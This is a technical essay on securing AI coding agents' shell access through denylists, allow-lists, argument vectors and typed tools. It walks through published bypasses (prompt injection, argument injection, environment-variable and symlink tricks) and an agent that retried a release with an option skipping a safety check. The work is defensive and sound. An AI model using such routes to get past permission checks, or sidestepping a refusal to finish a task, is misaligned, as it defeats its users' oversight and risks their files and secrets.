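The best case for a denylist is that most dangerous commands are mistakes, which a model usually writes in their ordinary form. What matters then is how often the model uses each command when it makes a mistake, not how many commands the list omits:

```text
share of accidents stopped = sum over all commands c of p(c) × blocked(c)
```

Here p(c) is the probability that the model uses command c for the mistaken action, and blocked(c) is 1 if the list rejects c and 0 otherwise. Suppose a host has twenty commands that delete files, and the model uses `bin` for 95% of its mistaken deletions. A list that blocks only `bin` stops those deletions, but an attacker who controls the model's choice can bypass the list with any of the other nineteen commands.

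Mistakes by the model seem to be common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them, and prompt injection played a part in 21. In one case an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell treated that character as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the folder. A short rule against deleting the home folder could have prevented this. These counts may understate attacks, because people are more likely to notice and report a missing folder than a stolen password. They also can't show how often denylists work, since people rarely report accidents that were prevented.

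Many accidents involve a command that is normally acceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Developers routinely delete old branches, so a rule against deleting them would block ordinary work. The command's name also doesn't show whether the user wanted these particular branches deleted.

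An honest agent may also try to get around a refusal so that it can finish its task. In another of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. If the agent in the `bin` example finds another command after 40% of refusals, the share of accidents stopped falls from 95% to 57%.

The number of refusals doesn't show how useful a list is. Over seven weeks, Roy's agent received 64 refusals, including 26 for destructive commands. A common case was a routine rebuild, in which a single line deleted old build files, then prepared and compiled new ones. The filter refused the whole line because of the deletion, so at least some refusals stopped useful work without preventing an accident.

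Researchers could get better evidence by giving agents identical tasks on disposable copies of a project, with and without the denylist. They would compare the damage to files and the work left unfinished, and check whether each agent stopped after a refusal, asked for help or caused the same damage another way. With ordinary tasks, if accidents happened in one session per thousand and the denylist halved them, the study would need about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tasks designed to provoke mistakes would need far fewer sessions, but the results would be weaker evidence about everyday use.

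### What a 93% approval rate shows

When a command isn't on either list, many agents ask the user. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of these prompts, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Chen and Lin cite the figure to argue that asking the user is now little different from allowing the command, which leaves the denylist as the main protection.

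A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If 7% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 93% of all requests, but so does someone who refuses 7% at random without reading any. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare how often each approves harmless and harmful requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of 34 participants who don't work in software approved or refused each action of a simulated assistant. They approved 94% of the actions that their task required and 40% of those that went beyond it. Although they distinguished between the two, at those rates they would still approve 93% of all prompts if only about 2% of the requests went beyond the task. Some approvals of actions beyond the task may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport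 without having asked for a call, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the current approval rate at 97% and reports stronger evidence of inattention from a blind test. Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and fatigue may not explain all of the decline.

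According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may give them more to disagree with, but the difference shows that they don't accept every dialogue by reflex.

Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review an agent's permission requests. Of the 107 practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who review the agent's code carefully approved actions this way nearly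 as often as the others.

Careful reading doesn't help if a prompt doesn't show what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their 290 reports. One prompt showed a routine-looking setup command but nothing about the code in the script it would run.

Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default sent most of these decisions to an automated reviewer, at first on individual and team plans. In Anthropic's blind test, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The reviewer makes the denylist less important in Claude Code than Chen and Lin assumed, but it also relies on a list. Some users have rules that permit every use of a program that can run arbitrary code, which would let commands skip the reviewer, so Claude Code suspends these rules for a list of known programs. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete", and Chen and Lin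 found a widely installed command missing from this one.

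## Allow-lists and what they leave open

An allow-list contains the commands, or forms of command, that an agent may run without asking. The agent refuses everything else or refers it to a person. Suppose the host with five invented commands had an allow-list containing only `tally diary.txt`, which prints the number of lines in the diary. The agent could not read, copy or delete the diary without approval, even if the list's author had never thought about the commands that do those things. If someone installed a sixth command that prints files, the agent would have to ask before using it.

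Changing the default also changes what a mistake in the list costs:

| Mistake by the author | With a denylist | With an allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a command out | A harmful command may run | A harmless command waits for approval |
| Wrongly putting a command in | The agent refuses a harmless command | A harmful command may run |

When an allow-list omits a safe command, the user sees a needless prompt, which is inconvenient but makes the omission easy to find. An omission from a denylist may go unnoticed until a harmful command has run. Whoever writes an allow-list also has to understand only the commands on it, but must know everything each one can do in the form permitted.

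### Cursor withdraws its denylist

Cursor once let users keep a denylist of commands that its agent could not run automatically. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Backslash reported at least four ways around it. According to Information Security Buzz, Cursor at first replied that more careful users would have blocked the commands that made the bypasses possible. The researchers answered that any command on the list has infinitely many equivalents that are not on it. Cursor confirmed that it would deprecate the denylist in version 1.3, and the researchers advised users to switch to its allow-list in the meantime.

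Some users missed the old setting. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user wanted harmless commands to run automatically and risky ones, such as deletions, to require approval every time. The thread also includes a complaint that the agent deleted project files without approval while supposedly running in a sandbox. A sandbox that lets an agent edit a project usually lets it delete the project's files too, so a short denylist could still have helped prevent accidents.

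From version 1.3.4 until 2.0, Cursor misread one kind of shell expansion, so a command that was not on its allow-list could run inside one that was, according to *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) by HiddenLayer, an AI security company. Cursor told HiddenLayer that the list was "best-effort, not a security boundary", and Cursor's *Agent Security* does not call it a security control either.

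Cursor's *Run Modes* now recommends the allow-list for a small set of trusted actions that the agent repeats. In Auto-review mode, an unlisted shell command runs in a sandbox where possible, and an automated reviewer handles the rest. This mode therefore doesn't refuse unlisted commands by default, and the list mainly determines which commands skip the sandbox and the reviewer.

### Claude Code replaces its list of forbidden arguments

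Claude Code used an allow-list for programs and a denylist for their arguments. It ran certain programs without asking for permission because they normally only read data. Some of these programs have options that do more, so Anthropic added patterns to catch the dangerous options.

*Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) reports eight ways to run arbitrary commands without approval. Some relied on dangerous features that the patterns did not cover. Others relied on text that Claude Code interpreted differently from the shell or the program that received it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and notes that an attacker would need to get untrusted content into the model's context. RyotaK reports that Anthropic fixed the flaws in version 1.0.93 by replacing the denylist of arguments with an allow-list.

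According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code prompts the user in several cases where the outcome is uncertain. If it cannot fully parse a command, it does not treat the command as read-only. Commands longer than 10,000 characters always need approval in manual mode. Allow rules also match more narrowly than deny rules. When a line contains several commands, all of them must be allowed for the line to run without a prompt, but a single denied command blocks it.

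An allow-list still depends on interpreting the command correctly. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) describes two flaws published in October 2026 in which an agent's check and the shell interpreted the same text differently. Mistral fixed its coding agent, Mistral Vibe, in version 2.25.4. The developers of the other agent, Roo Code, had archived the project in May, so its users will not receive a fix.

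### A program's name does not fix what it does

Even a check that parses every command correctly can permit too much. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in October 2025, described attacks on three popular agents that ran certain programs without asking for approval. The attacks used argument injection, which means controlling a permitted program's options or arguments to change what it does. A program for searching files, for example, may also have an option that writes a file or starts another program, but the agents' developers had assumed that a program's name determines its effect.

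Most such agents start programs without a shell, according to Trail of Bits, but the programs still interpret their own arguments, as `wc` does.

The fix depends on who writes the options. If the developer fixes them and the model supplies only a value, the danger is a value that begins with a hyphen. Most Unix programs accept a separator, `--`, after which they treat every argument as an ordinary value. The line counter needs one more string:

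```python
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", path], capture_output=True, text=True)
```

After the `--` separator, `wc` treats `-draft.txt` as a file name. The separator does not help if the model also writes the options, because the model can put them before the separator. In that case the developer has to list the permitted options and refuse all others. Forbidding only the dangerous options would require knowing every option of every permitted program, and Trail of Bits points out that common utilities have hundreds between them.

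Matching the command as text is also unreliable. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile", because users can write the same request with its options in another order or with a variable. If a permission rule doesn't match one of these variations, the user only has to answer a prompt. A wildcard at the end of the rule is more dangerous, because it accepts any further options.

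Argument injection can happen without a language model. The Claude Agent SDK for Python, a library for building agents, passed saved session identifiers to another program without checking them. KIberblick explains that that program treated an identifier beginning with a hyphen as an option, which an attacker could use to run commands. The flaw exposed only applications that accepted session identifiers from outsiders, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.121 of the library.

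### The environment is not neutral

A program also inherits environment variables, named settings that can select its configuration files or the helper programs it starts. Two runs with the same argument vector can therefore do different things. An allow-list that checks only the command relies on these settings being harmless.

In Cursor, some commands built into the shell could run without approval even though they were not on the user's allow-list, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026). An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent change environment variables with these commands, and so alter what a trusted program did later, even if each later command looked ordinary. Cursor fixed this in version 2.3.

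A shell lets the user set variables at the start of a line, before the program's name. Mistral Vibe ignored these assignments when it decided whether a command needed approval. HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-87987 and explains that it could make a permitted program, such as the version-control program Git, run arbitrary code. HiddenLayer names no fixed version. A design can prevent this flaw by treating the assignments as part of the command. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command skips only assignments to certain variables that Anthropic considers safe. A rule that forbids a command skips assignments to any variable, so an assignment cannot hide the command.

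The terminal program Warp had a related flaw: its denylist checked commands before processing the variable assignments that preceded them. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48721* lists a version from May 2026 as the fix. The order of these two steps matters for allow-lists as well as denylists.

A denylist of dangerous environment variables is hard to complete because programs can define variables of their own. OpenClaw's list left out several that affect how other programs start, according to *CVE-2026-43584* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.4.10. It is safer to start each program with an empty environment and add only the variables it needs.

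### Reading is not harmless everywhere

Many allow-lists begin with programs that only read, since they can't damage a file. Mistral Vibe's developers added 31 such commands to the set that ran automatically, but without the usual restriction that keeps commands inside the workspace, the folder where the agent is supposed to work. The agent could then read files anywhere on the computer without approval. HiddenLayer lists this as CVE-2026-87988 and doesn't name a fixed version. The fix is to check where a path leads as well as what the program does.

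Reading outside the workspace is risky because an agent puts a command's output into its next prompt. A password in that output goes to the company that runs the model, and a later command or web request may pass it on. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in Claude Code, whose overly broad allow-list let the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. Each permitted command may look acceptable alone, so whoever writes an allow-list also has to consider what the commands can do together.

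Vendors differ on how strictly to limit file reads. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends preventing reads outside the workspace but calls only the limits on network access and writing "mandatory". Anthropic has a setting that blocks reads outside the working folders. If an agent has no network access beyond the model itself, a stray read does less harm, though the model's provider still receives the text.

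### A strict rule for one Git operation

A rule that avoids all three assumptions has to cover the program, its arguments, its environment and the files it uses. The rule below lets an agent use Git to list recent changes to a single file. It takes a list of literal words that a parser has extracted from the model's command. "Refuse" can also mean referring the command to a person.

```text
function recent_changes(words, workspace):

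    # Program, subcommand, options and separator
    if words do not have the form  git log OPTIONS -- FILE:
        refuse
    for each option in OPTIONS:
        if it is not --oneline, --reverse, or
           -n followed by a whole number from 1 to 50:
            refuse

    # Path
    file = resolve(workspace, FILE)    # follow ".." and symbolic links
    if file is not inside workspace:
        refuse

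    # Environment and settings
    environment = {PATH: "/usr/bin", HOME: an empty folder}
    if Git would read any setting that is not on the approved list:
        refuse

    return ["/usr/bin/git", "--no-pager", "--literal-pathspecs", "log"]
           + OPTIONS + ["--", file],
           environment
```

The agent then runs Git in the workspace with exactly this argument vector and environment. The full path prevents another program called `git` from running instead. `--no-pager` stops Git from sending its output to a separate viewing program. Git can expand wildcards even without a shell, so `--literal-pathspecs` makes it treat the file name literally.

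Three harmless requests show how the rule works:

| What the user wants | Command from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The last five changes to `notes.txt` | `git log -n 5 -- notes.txt` | Runs |
| The last five changes to `-draft.txt` | `git log -n 5 -- -draft.txt` | Runs, because a word after the separator is a file name |
| The last five changes to a file in a neighbouring project | `git log -n 5 -- ../holiday/plans.txt` | Refused, because the resolved path is outside the workspace |

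The rule resolves the path before checking it because a symbolic link inside the workspace can point to a file outside it. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes what happens without this step. Researchers at the security company Wiz put such links in a project, and several assistants asked for approval to edit a harmless-looking file when the edit would change a sensitive one. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw. Anthropic disputed that it was a flaw, arguing that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision, though a user who is shown the wrong file name can't make an informed one.

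The check on Git's settings matters even for a command that only lists changes, because Git can start programs that its configuration names, and a project can come with its own configuration. In Mistral Vibe before version 2.23.3, a crafted project could run commands when the agent checked the project's Git status, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-67623*. An approved list of settings might contain the project's address and the user's name. It would leave out any setting that starts a program, including one that a later version of Git introduces.

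The agent must also be unable to edit these settings, or it could change one after the check. Cursor did not protect them properly before version 2.5. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes how a manipulated agent could write to Git's settings and hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), causing code to run outside the sandbox later. NVIDIA lists blocking writes to configuration files as a mandatory control.

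### What refusal costs

The Git rule takes about twenty lines to permit one operation. If a user asks for last week's changes, the agent needs a date option, which the rule refuses. Adding the option is easy, but someone has to read its documentation and confirm that it does nothing else. The team has to repeat this work for other operations and programs. If an upgrade introduces a new option, the rule still refuses it. But an upgrade can also change what a listed option does, so the team should review its rules when it upgrades a program.

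Some tasks remain unsafe whatever rules an allow-list sets for arguments. Coding agents need to run a project's tests, and the tests are code that the agent can edit, so a rule that fixes every word of the test command still lets the agent run any program it writes. The team can refuse the task, ask for approval each time, or permit it and rely on a sandbox to limit the damage. Running tests is a central part of a coding agent's job, so a strict allow-list can't be the only protection.

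Refusals also create pressure to widen the list. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes replacing detailed rules with a broad permission because the permission prompts continued. The developer also warns that allowing a program by name can permit far more than the task requires. For instance, a tool for managing cloud services can read logs and change the infrastructure.

The approval prompt can widen the list too. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests with `npm test`, the user can choose an answer that permits the command with any further arguments. The permission also applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Claude Code offers this choice only if the prompt can show everything it would permit, but the user has still seen only one example run. Enforcement of stored permissions can also fail, as it did in OpenClaw's CVE-2026-22175. NVIDIA considers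 a single approval inadequate for repeated actions that cross a sandbox boundary.

A team can reduce approval prompts without permitting whole programs. Suppose an agent makes 40 unlisted requests a day, and 30 of them take one of four forms. Four narrow rules, one for each form, would remove those 30 prompts. Permitting the programs by name might remove a few more, but it would also permit every other use of those programs. A log of refused requests shows which narrow rules are worth writing.

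### When an analyser can treat the rule as a sanitiser

A static analyser can stop tracking taint at an allow-list rule if the rule has this property:

```text
for every list of words w that the rule accepts,
and every state s in which the agent may start the result:
    the policy permits run(rule(w), s)
```

Here rule(w) is the argument vector and environment that the rule returns. The condition is the earlier one for an adequate sanitiser, applied to everything the program receives. A list of program names usually fails it, because the arguments and environment can still vary. The Git rule fixes most of what could vary. If the policy permits listing changes to files in the workspace, an auditor must confirm that none of the three options does anything else, that every approved setting is harmless, and that the agent cannot replace Git or change its settings between the check and the run.

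The property concerns the value that the rule returns, so the agent has to run that value. These two pieces of code may use equally careful checks:

```python
# The analyser should still report this path
if is_allowed(command):
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)

# The analyser can stop tracking taint at the rule's result
argv, environment = recent_changes(words, workspace)
subprocess.run(argv, env=environment, cwd=workspace)
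```

In the first, the shell still expands the original string after the check, whereas in the second, Git receives the strings that passed the check. `recent_changes` must raise an error when the check fails, so that the next line never runs. The developer should mark only the return value of `recent_changes` as safe, and only for sinks that start programs. `words` stays tainted because another part of the agent might pass it to a shell.

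Git's output stays tainted as well, because anyone who contributed to the project may have written the descriptions of its changes.

The analyser also needs the full set of rules that will be in force. If users can save new permissions while the agent runs, those permissions are stored in a settings file that the analyser probably doesn't read. A user can then permit all uses of a program with one keystroke, even if an auditor has proved every rule in the source code adequate. The analyser should treat the check as a sanitiser only if the program accepts no rules beyond those the auditor examined.

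## Typed tools in place of command strings

The Git rule takes apart a command that the model wrote and builds a new one from the pieces it accepts. With a typed interface, the model instead chooses a function that the developer has defined and fills in its arguments, which have restricted types. The developer's code then builds the operation, so the model never writes a command. To list recent changes, for example, the model would supply a file and a number from 1 to 50. The function would have no argument for an extra option, a variable assignment or a second command, so the code wouldn't have to check for them.

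### Four versions of the line counter

How much control the model keeps depends on the types. In the first version of the line counter, the only argument is a free string:

```python
def run_command(command):
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

The model can count lines by writing `wc -l notes.txt`, but it can also write anything else that the agent has permission to run.

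The second version fixes the program and its option:

```python
def count_lines(path):
    return subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", path],
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

The model now controls only the path, but the path can still point to any file the agent can read. `wc` reveals little beyond a file's length, but a tool that returned the contents would expose any of those files in full. `wc` also treats the path `-` as standard input, even after the `--` separator.

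In the third version, the path has a type of its own. `WORKSPACE` is the resolved location of the permitted folder:

```python
class WorkspacePath:
    def __init__(self, text):
        full = (WORKSPACE / text).resolve()
        if not full.is_relative_to(WORKSPACE):
            raise ValueError("This path leads outside the workspace")
        self.full = full

def count_lines(path: WorkspacePath):
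    return subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", str(path.full)],
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

The constructor follows symbolic links and `..` before it checks the location. It also turns a single hyphen into the full path of a file with that name. The model can still choose any file in the workspace, including one that holds a password. Another process could also replace the file with a link to somewhere else in the short time between the check and when `wc` opens the file.

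The fourth version closes that gap by having the program choose the file first. When the user attaches a file, the program opens it and gives the model only a label:

```python
OPEN_FILES = {"file-1": open(users_choice, "rb", buffering=0)}

def count_lines(label):
    file = OPEN_FILES[label]
    file.seek(0)
    return subprocess.run(["wc", "-l"], stdin=file,
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
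```

The open file is a handle, which keeps referring to the same file even if someone changes what its name points to. `wc` reads from the handle and never receives the file's name. The model can choose only among files the user has already selected, and decide whether and when to run `wc` on them. An unknown label raises an error.

The output is also safer. When `wc` receives a file name, it prints that name after the count, so a stranger who named the file could get text into the model's next prompt. Here `wc` receives no file name, so it prints only the count.

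Each restriction also removes a useful capability. The fourth version can't find the longest file in a folder unless the program opens every file there first. A developer should choose the strictest version that can still do the task.

### A declared path inside a shell string

A tool's schema describes what the model may send, but it doesn't control what the tool's code does with that input. Sun and colleagues point out that MCP standardises the format of a call but doesn't enforce limits on privileges or check that a tool's behaviour matches its description.

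VIPER-MCP found a flaw in bytebot's file-writing tool. The tool declares a destination path and the file's contents as separate arguments, so the model sees a typed interface. But its code inserts the path, without validating or escaping it, into shell commands that run through `sudo`. A path can therefore satisfy the schema and still start another program with full administrator rights inside bytebot's container. Nothing in the tool's description indicates this.

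An argument vector would remove the injection. The tool could still write with administrator rights to any path in the model's output, so it also needs a path type like `WorkspacePath` and lower privileges.

A stricter schema can help, for example by permitting only the labels of open files. The server still has to check the arguments, because a client can send a call that ignores the schema.

### Strings that only a developer can write

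Bytebot's code treated a path from the model and a command from the developer as the same kind of string. A type checker can keep them apart. It examines a program without running it and reports any value whose type doesn't match what a function expects.

Python has had a type for this purpose since version 3.11. Srinivasan and Bleaney (2021), in *PEP 675*, a formal proposal for a change to the language, introduced `LiteralString`, which covers strings made entirely from text in the source code. The main rules are short:

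- A quoted string in the source code is a `LiteralString`.
- Joining two of them gives another, but joining one to an ordinary `str` gives a `str`.
- A function that expects a `str` accepts a `LiteralString`, but not the reverse.

This is Denning's two-class lattice, with `LiteralString` as the untainted class and `str` as the tainted one. A developer can use it to protect a shell:

```python
def run_shell(command: LiteralString) -> str: ...

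def list_folder() -> str:
    return run_shell("ls")               # accepted

def count_lines(path: str) -> str:
    return run_shell("wc -l " + path)    # error: this is a str
```

The type checker rejects any string that it can't trace to the source code, so nobody has to list model calls or find the wrappers around them. A taint analyser would need that information to identify `path` as model output.

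The checker also examines each function separately, relying on the declared types of any functions called inside it, so it doesn't have to follow the path through the whole program. Those declarations work like data-flow summaries, except that the checker verifies each one when it reaches that function's body. It would report the error in `count_lines` even if the only call to that function went through a table of tools that an analyser couldn't follow.

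Declarations can also distinguish between calls to the same method. *PEP 675* gives methods such as `strip` two signatures, one that takes and returns a `LiteralString` and one that takes and returns a `str`. Trimming a fixed string therefore leaves it trusted, even if the program also trims a model's reply elsewhere.

Srinivasan and Bleaney estimate that a type checker takes seconds where a taint analyser takes minutes. They also argue that the work should fall to a library's author, who can declare the requirement once, so that each user doesn't have to set up an analyser. In a sample of projects that used Python's `sqlite3` database library, about 67% of calls passed a fixed query directly and 33% passed a variable that could be unsafe. `LiteralString` would accept the first group unchanged and reject calls in the second only if the query contained outside text.

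Like most taint analysers, `LiteralString` covers only explicit flows. Some checkers treat `command` as a literal inside a branch such as `if command == "ls"`, so an allow-list of exact commands passes without a special rule. A function could also rebuild a model's reply from a table of single-character literals, and the result would count as a `LiteralString`. Srinivasan and Bleaney accept this because they designed the type to catch honest mistakes, not to stop a malicious developer.

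A `LiteralString` can't contain the model's path, so the path has to travel separately. This works even when the developer wants a shell, for instance to connect several programs:

```python
def run_script(script: LiteralString, *values: str) -> str:
    return subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", script, "sh", *values],
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout

run_script('sort -- "$1" | uniq | wc -l', path)
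```

The script counts the distinct lines in a file. The shell parses the script before replacing `$1` with the path, so it treats an ampersand in the path as an ordinary character. The developer has to keep the double quotes around `$1`, or the shell will split a path that contains a space. This version also needs a path check.

### Values that must pass a check

A type for values from the model has to record that a check took place, as `WorkspacePath` does. Python's `NewType`, which gives an existing type a second name, doesn't guarantee this. If a function required a `SafePath` defined this way instead of a `str`, any developer could write `SafePath(reply)`, and the type checker would accept it even though nothing had been checked. Srinivasan and Bleaney cite CVE-2020-13596 as a case where this approach failed in Django, a web framework with a similar type for safe text.

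`WorkspacePath` is stronger because its constructor performs the check. If a framework ignores the declaration and passes `count_lines` a plain string, the function fails, because a string has no `full` attribute. Some languages let a developer make a constructor private, so that no other code can create the value. Python doesn't enforce this, so an auditor should search for other code that creates a `WorkspacePath` or overwrites `full` after the check.

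Browsers have a comparable system called Trusted Types, in which dangerous functions accept only values that designated sanitising functions return. Srinivasan and Bleaney argue that it wouldn't work for shell commands. A sanitiser can make text on a web page inert, but a command has to stay executable, and no sanitiser can reliably separate its harmless parts from its harmful ones.

That argument is convincing for whole commands but doesn't apply to a path, which nobody needs to execute. `LiteralString` therefore suits the parts of an operation that the developer writes, while a checked type suits each value that the model supplies.

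With both in place, an auditor only has to read the constructor, confirm that the checker reports no errors, and look for places where the code bypasses the checker, rather than search the program for routes that carry unchecked text from the model to `wc`.

### Casts, JSON and untyped libraries

At run time a `LiteralString` is an ordinary string, so Python does not enforce the restriction. Edge (2022) explains that only people who run a type checker get the protection. A team should also test its checker by passing a non-literal string where a `LiteralString` is required, because a checker that treats `LiteralString` as another name for `str` would accept it.

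Developers can override the checker with a cast, which declares a value to have a given type, or with a comment that suppresses an error. Both leave a mark in the code that a reviewer can search for. The type `Any` is harder to notice. It tells the checker to accept a value everywhere, and Python's JSON decoder returns it, so the protection can vanish exactly where the model's text enters the program:

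```python
call = json.loads(reply)

command = call["arguments"]["command"]
run_shell(command)                              # no error: the type is Any

checked: str = call["arguments"]["command"]
run_shell(checked)                              # error: this is a str
```

Declaring the decoded value as a `str` restores the check for all the code that follows.

A tool function's declaration can contain the same mistake. Suppose a developer registers a tool with a `LiteralString` parameter. The type checker treats the parameter's value as a literal string, but a framework fills it with the model's text while the program runs. Parameters that a model fills should always have the type `str` or a type that the program checks at run time.

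For a library without type declarations, the checker reads a stub, a separate file that lists the types of the library's functions, and accepts it without examining the library's code. A stub that wrongly declares a `LiteralString` return type has the same effect as a wrong data-flow summary. Srinivasan and Bleaney advise stub authors to declare this type only when a function's result depends solely on its arguments and all of those arguments are literals. They advise against it for most methods, because the object may already hold a user's data.

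Standard functions are also slow to change. In *Accepting PEP 675*, the Python Steering Council approved the proposal but expected that widely used functions that accept any string would be hard to tighten. A team can avoid the wait by putting `run_shell` and `run_script` in one module and using a simple search rule to report every other call that starts a program.

### How maintainers repair tool servers

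The kind of mistake found in Bytebot is common among published flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 flaws in 45 tool servers. Of these, 27 were command injections, and nine let a caller reach files outside the intended folder. Forty of the 53 arose when a model called a tool, and the other 13 when the server registered its tools.

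Maintainers had repaired 41 of the flaws:

| Type of repair | Flaws |
|---|---:|
| Secure implementation | 19 |
| Sanitisation | 17 |
| Removal of the feature | 3 |
| Isolation | 2 |

Replacing a shell string with an argument vector would count as a new implementation, and escaping the string would count as sanitisation. Four of the 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable. Shi and colleagues don't break these down by type of repair, so their counts can't show whether sanitisation fails more often than a new implementation.

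A fix to Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into formatted text, was incomplete. Its tool accepted any web address, including those inside the server's own network. A maintainer added a check that allowed only web addresses and refused private ones, but a user pointed out that the check had known bypasses inherited from another project. Refusing private addresses is a form of denylist. A list of permitted sites would be stricter, but the tool is meant to convert whatever page the user names.

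The average repair changed 204 lines across 5.5 functions and 3.3 files, and took 37 days. Shi and colleagues conclude that repairs usually require more than a local edit. These averages can overstate the size of a typical repair, because a few large changes would raise them and a maintainer may include tests or unrelated work in the same change. Moving from `count_lines_shell` to `count_lines_argv` takes one line, but adding `WorkspacePath` to an existing server takes more because every function that passes a path along has to accept the new type.

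### Warnings in tool descriptions

Shi and colleagues propose warning the model about risks without changing the server's code. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's description and schema to predict what could go wrong, then adds a warning to the description that names the risky arguments and the kinds of request to refuse. Before each call, a reflection step prompts the model to reconsider whether the call is safe. Only 7% of the 1,856 tools that the researchers examined had any security guidance in their descriptions.

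They tested the idea on GPT-4o with 792 prompts designed to exploit the flaws they had collected. A prompt counted as successful if at least one attempt with it worked:

| Warning in the description | Success without reflection | Success with reflection |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 63.9% | 3.2% |
| General warning about this kind of flaw | 28.4% | 1.5% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |
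| Warning about the flaw that SpellSmith identified | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The last figure corresponds to a single prompt. Reflection accounted for most of the improvement, and a warning about the wrong flaw was almost as effective as one about the right flaw. This suggests that the warnings mainly make the model more cautious in general. All 792 prompts were attacks, so a model that refused every call would have scored 0%, and the results don't show how many legitimate calls the extra caution would block.

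A warning works only if the model follows it, and it leaves the dangerous code in place. Another agent may use a weaker model or skip the reflection step, and an attacker can keep trying new wording. `WorkspacePath` rejects any path outside the folder, no matter which model sent it or how persuasive the prompt was.

Shi and colleagues describe SpellSmith as comparable in effect to repairs in code. The figures for the two measure different things, so SpellSmith's lower rate (one successful prompt in 792, against four failures in 41 repairs) doesn't show that it works better. A correct repair stops every attack on that flaw, while a warning lowers the chance that each attack succeeds.

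Warnings are most useful when nobody can change the server. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days, but a user who depends on an affected server can add a warning the same day.

### What agents lose without a shell

Developers give agents a shell so that the agents can do things nobody planned for. A typed interface offers only the operations its designers thought of, and the evidence shows that this is a real drawback.

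Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave the same models different interfaces on two sets of office tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, with 174 tasks that involve files, shared services and simulated colleagues. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The scores measure how much of each task an agent completed. In the middle column, the model could write short programs, but these could act only through the typed tools:

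| Tasks and model | Typed tools | Programs over typed tools | Shell only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

The shell won every comparison, and it used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than the typed tools.

Part of the gap may come from the particular tools on offer. TheAgentCompany came without typed tools, so the researchers wrote 60 of their own, which didn't cover everything a shell could reach. On APEX-Agents, which came with its own tools, the shell's advantage was much smaller, at five to seven percentage points. The interface made the most difference in software engineering and the least in corporate law.

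The ability to combine many steps in one call may not be enough to explain the shell's higher scores. More than 90% of shell calls combined steps, but programs that call typed tools can do the same, and they scored far below the shell. However, about a third of these programs failed on TheAgentCompany, compared with 7% of direct calls to typed tools, so the test may understate what a model could achieve with a better version of this approach.

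In another part of the experiment, some agents had a shell and a folder where they could save scripts for later tasks. Mak and colleagues compared the 30 most-used scripts with existing typed tools and found a counterpart for 23, so tool designers had already anticipated most of what the agents built repeatedly. But the two most popular scripts on APEX-Agents, which extracted text from documents and searched office files, had no counterpart. A team could use a list like this to decide which typed functions to add, though it would miss the one-off commands that agents never save, where a shell may be most valuable.

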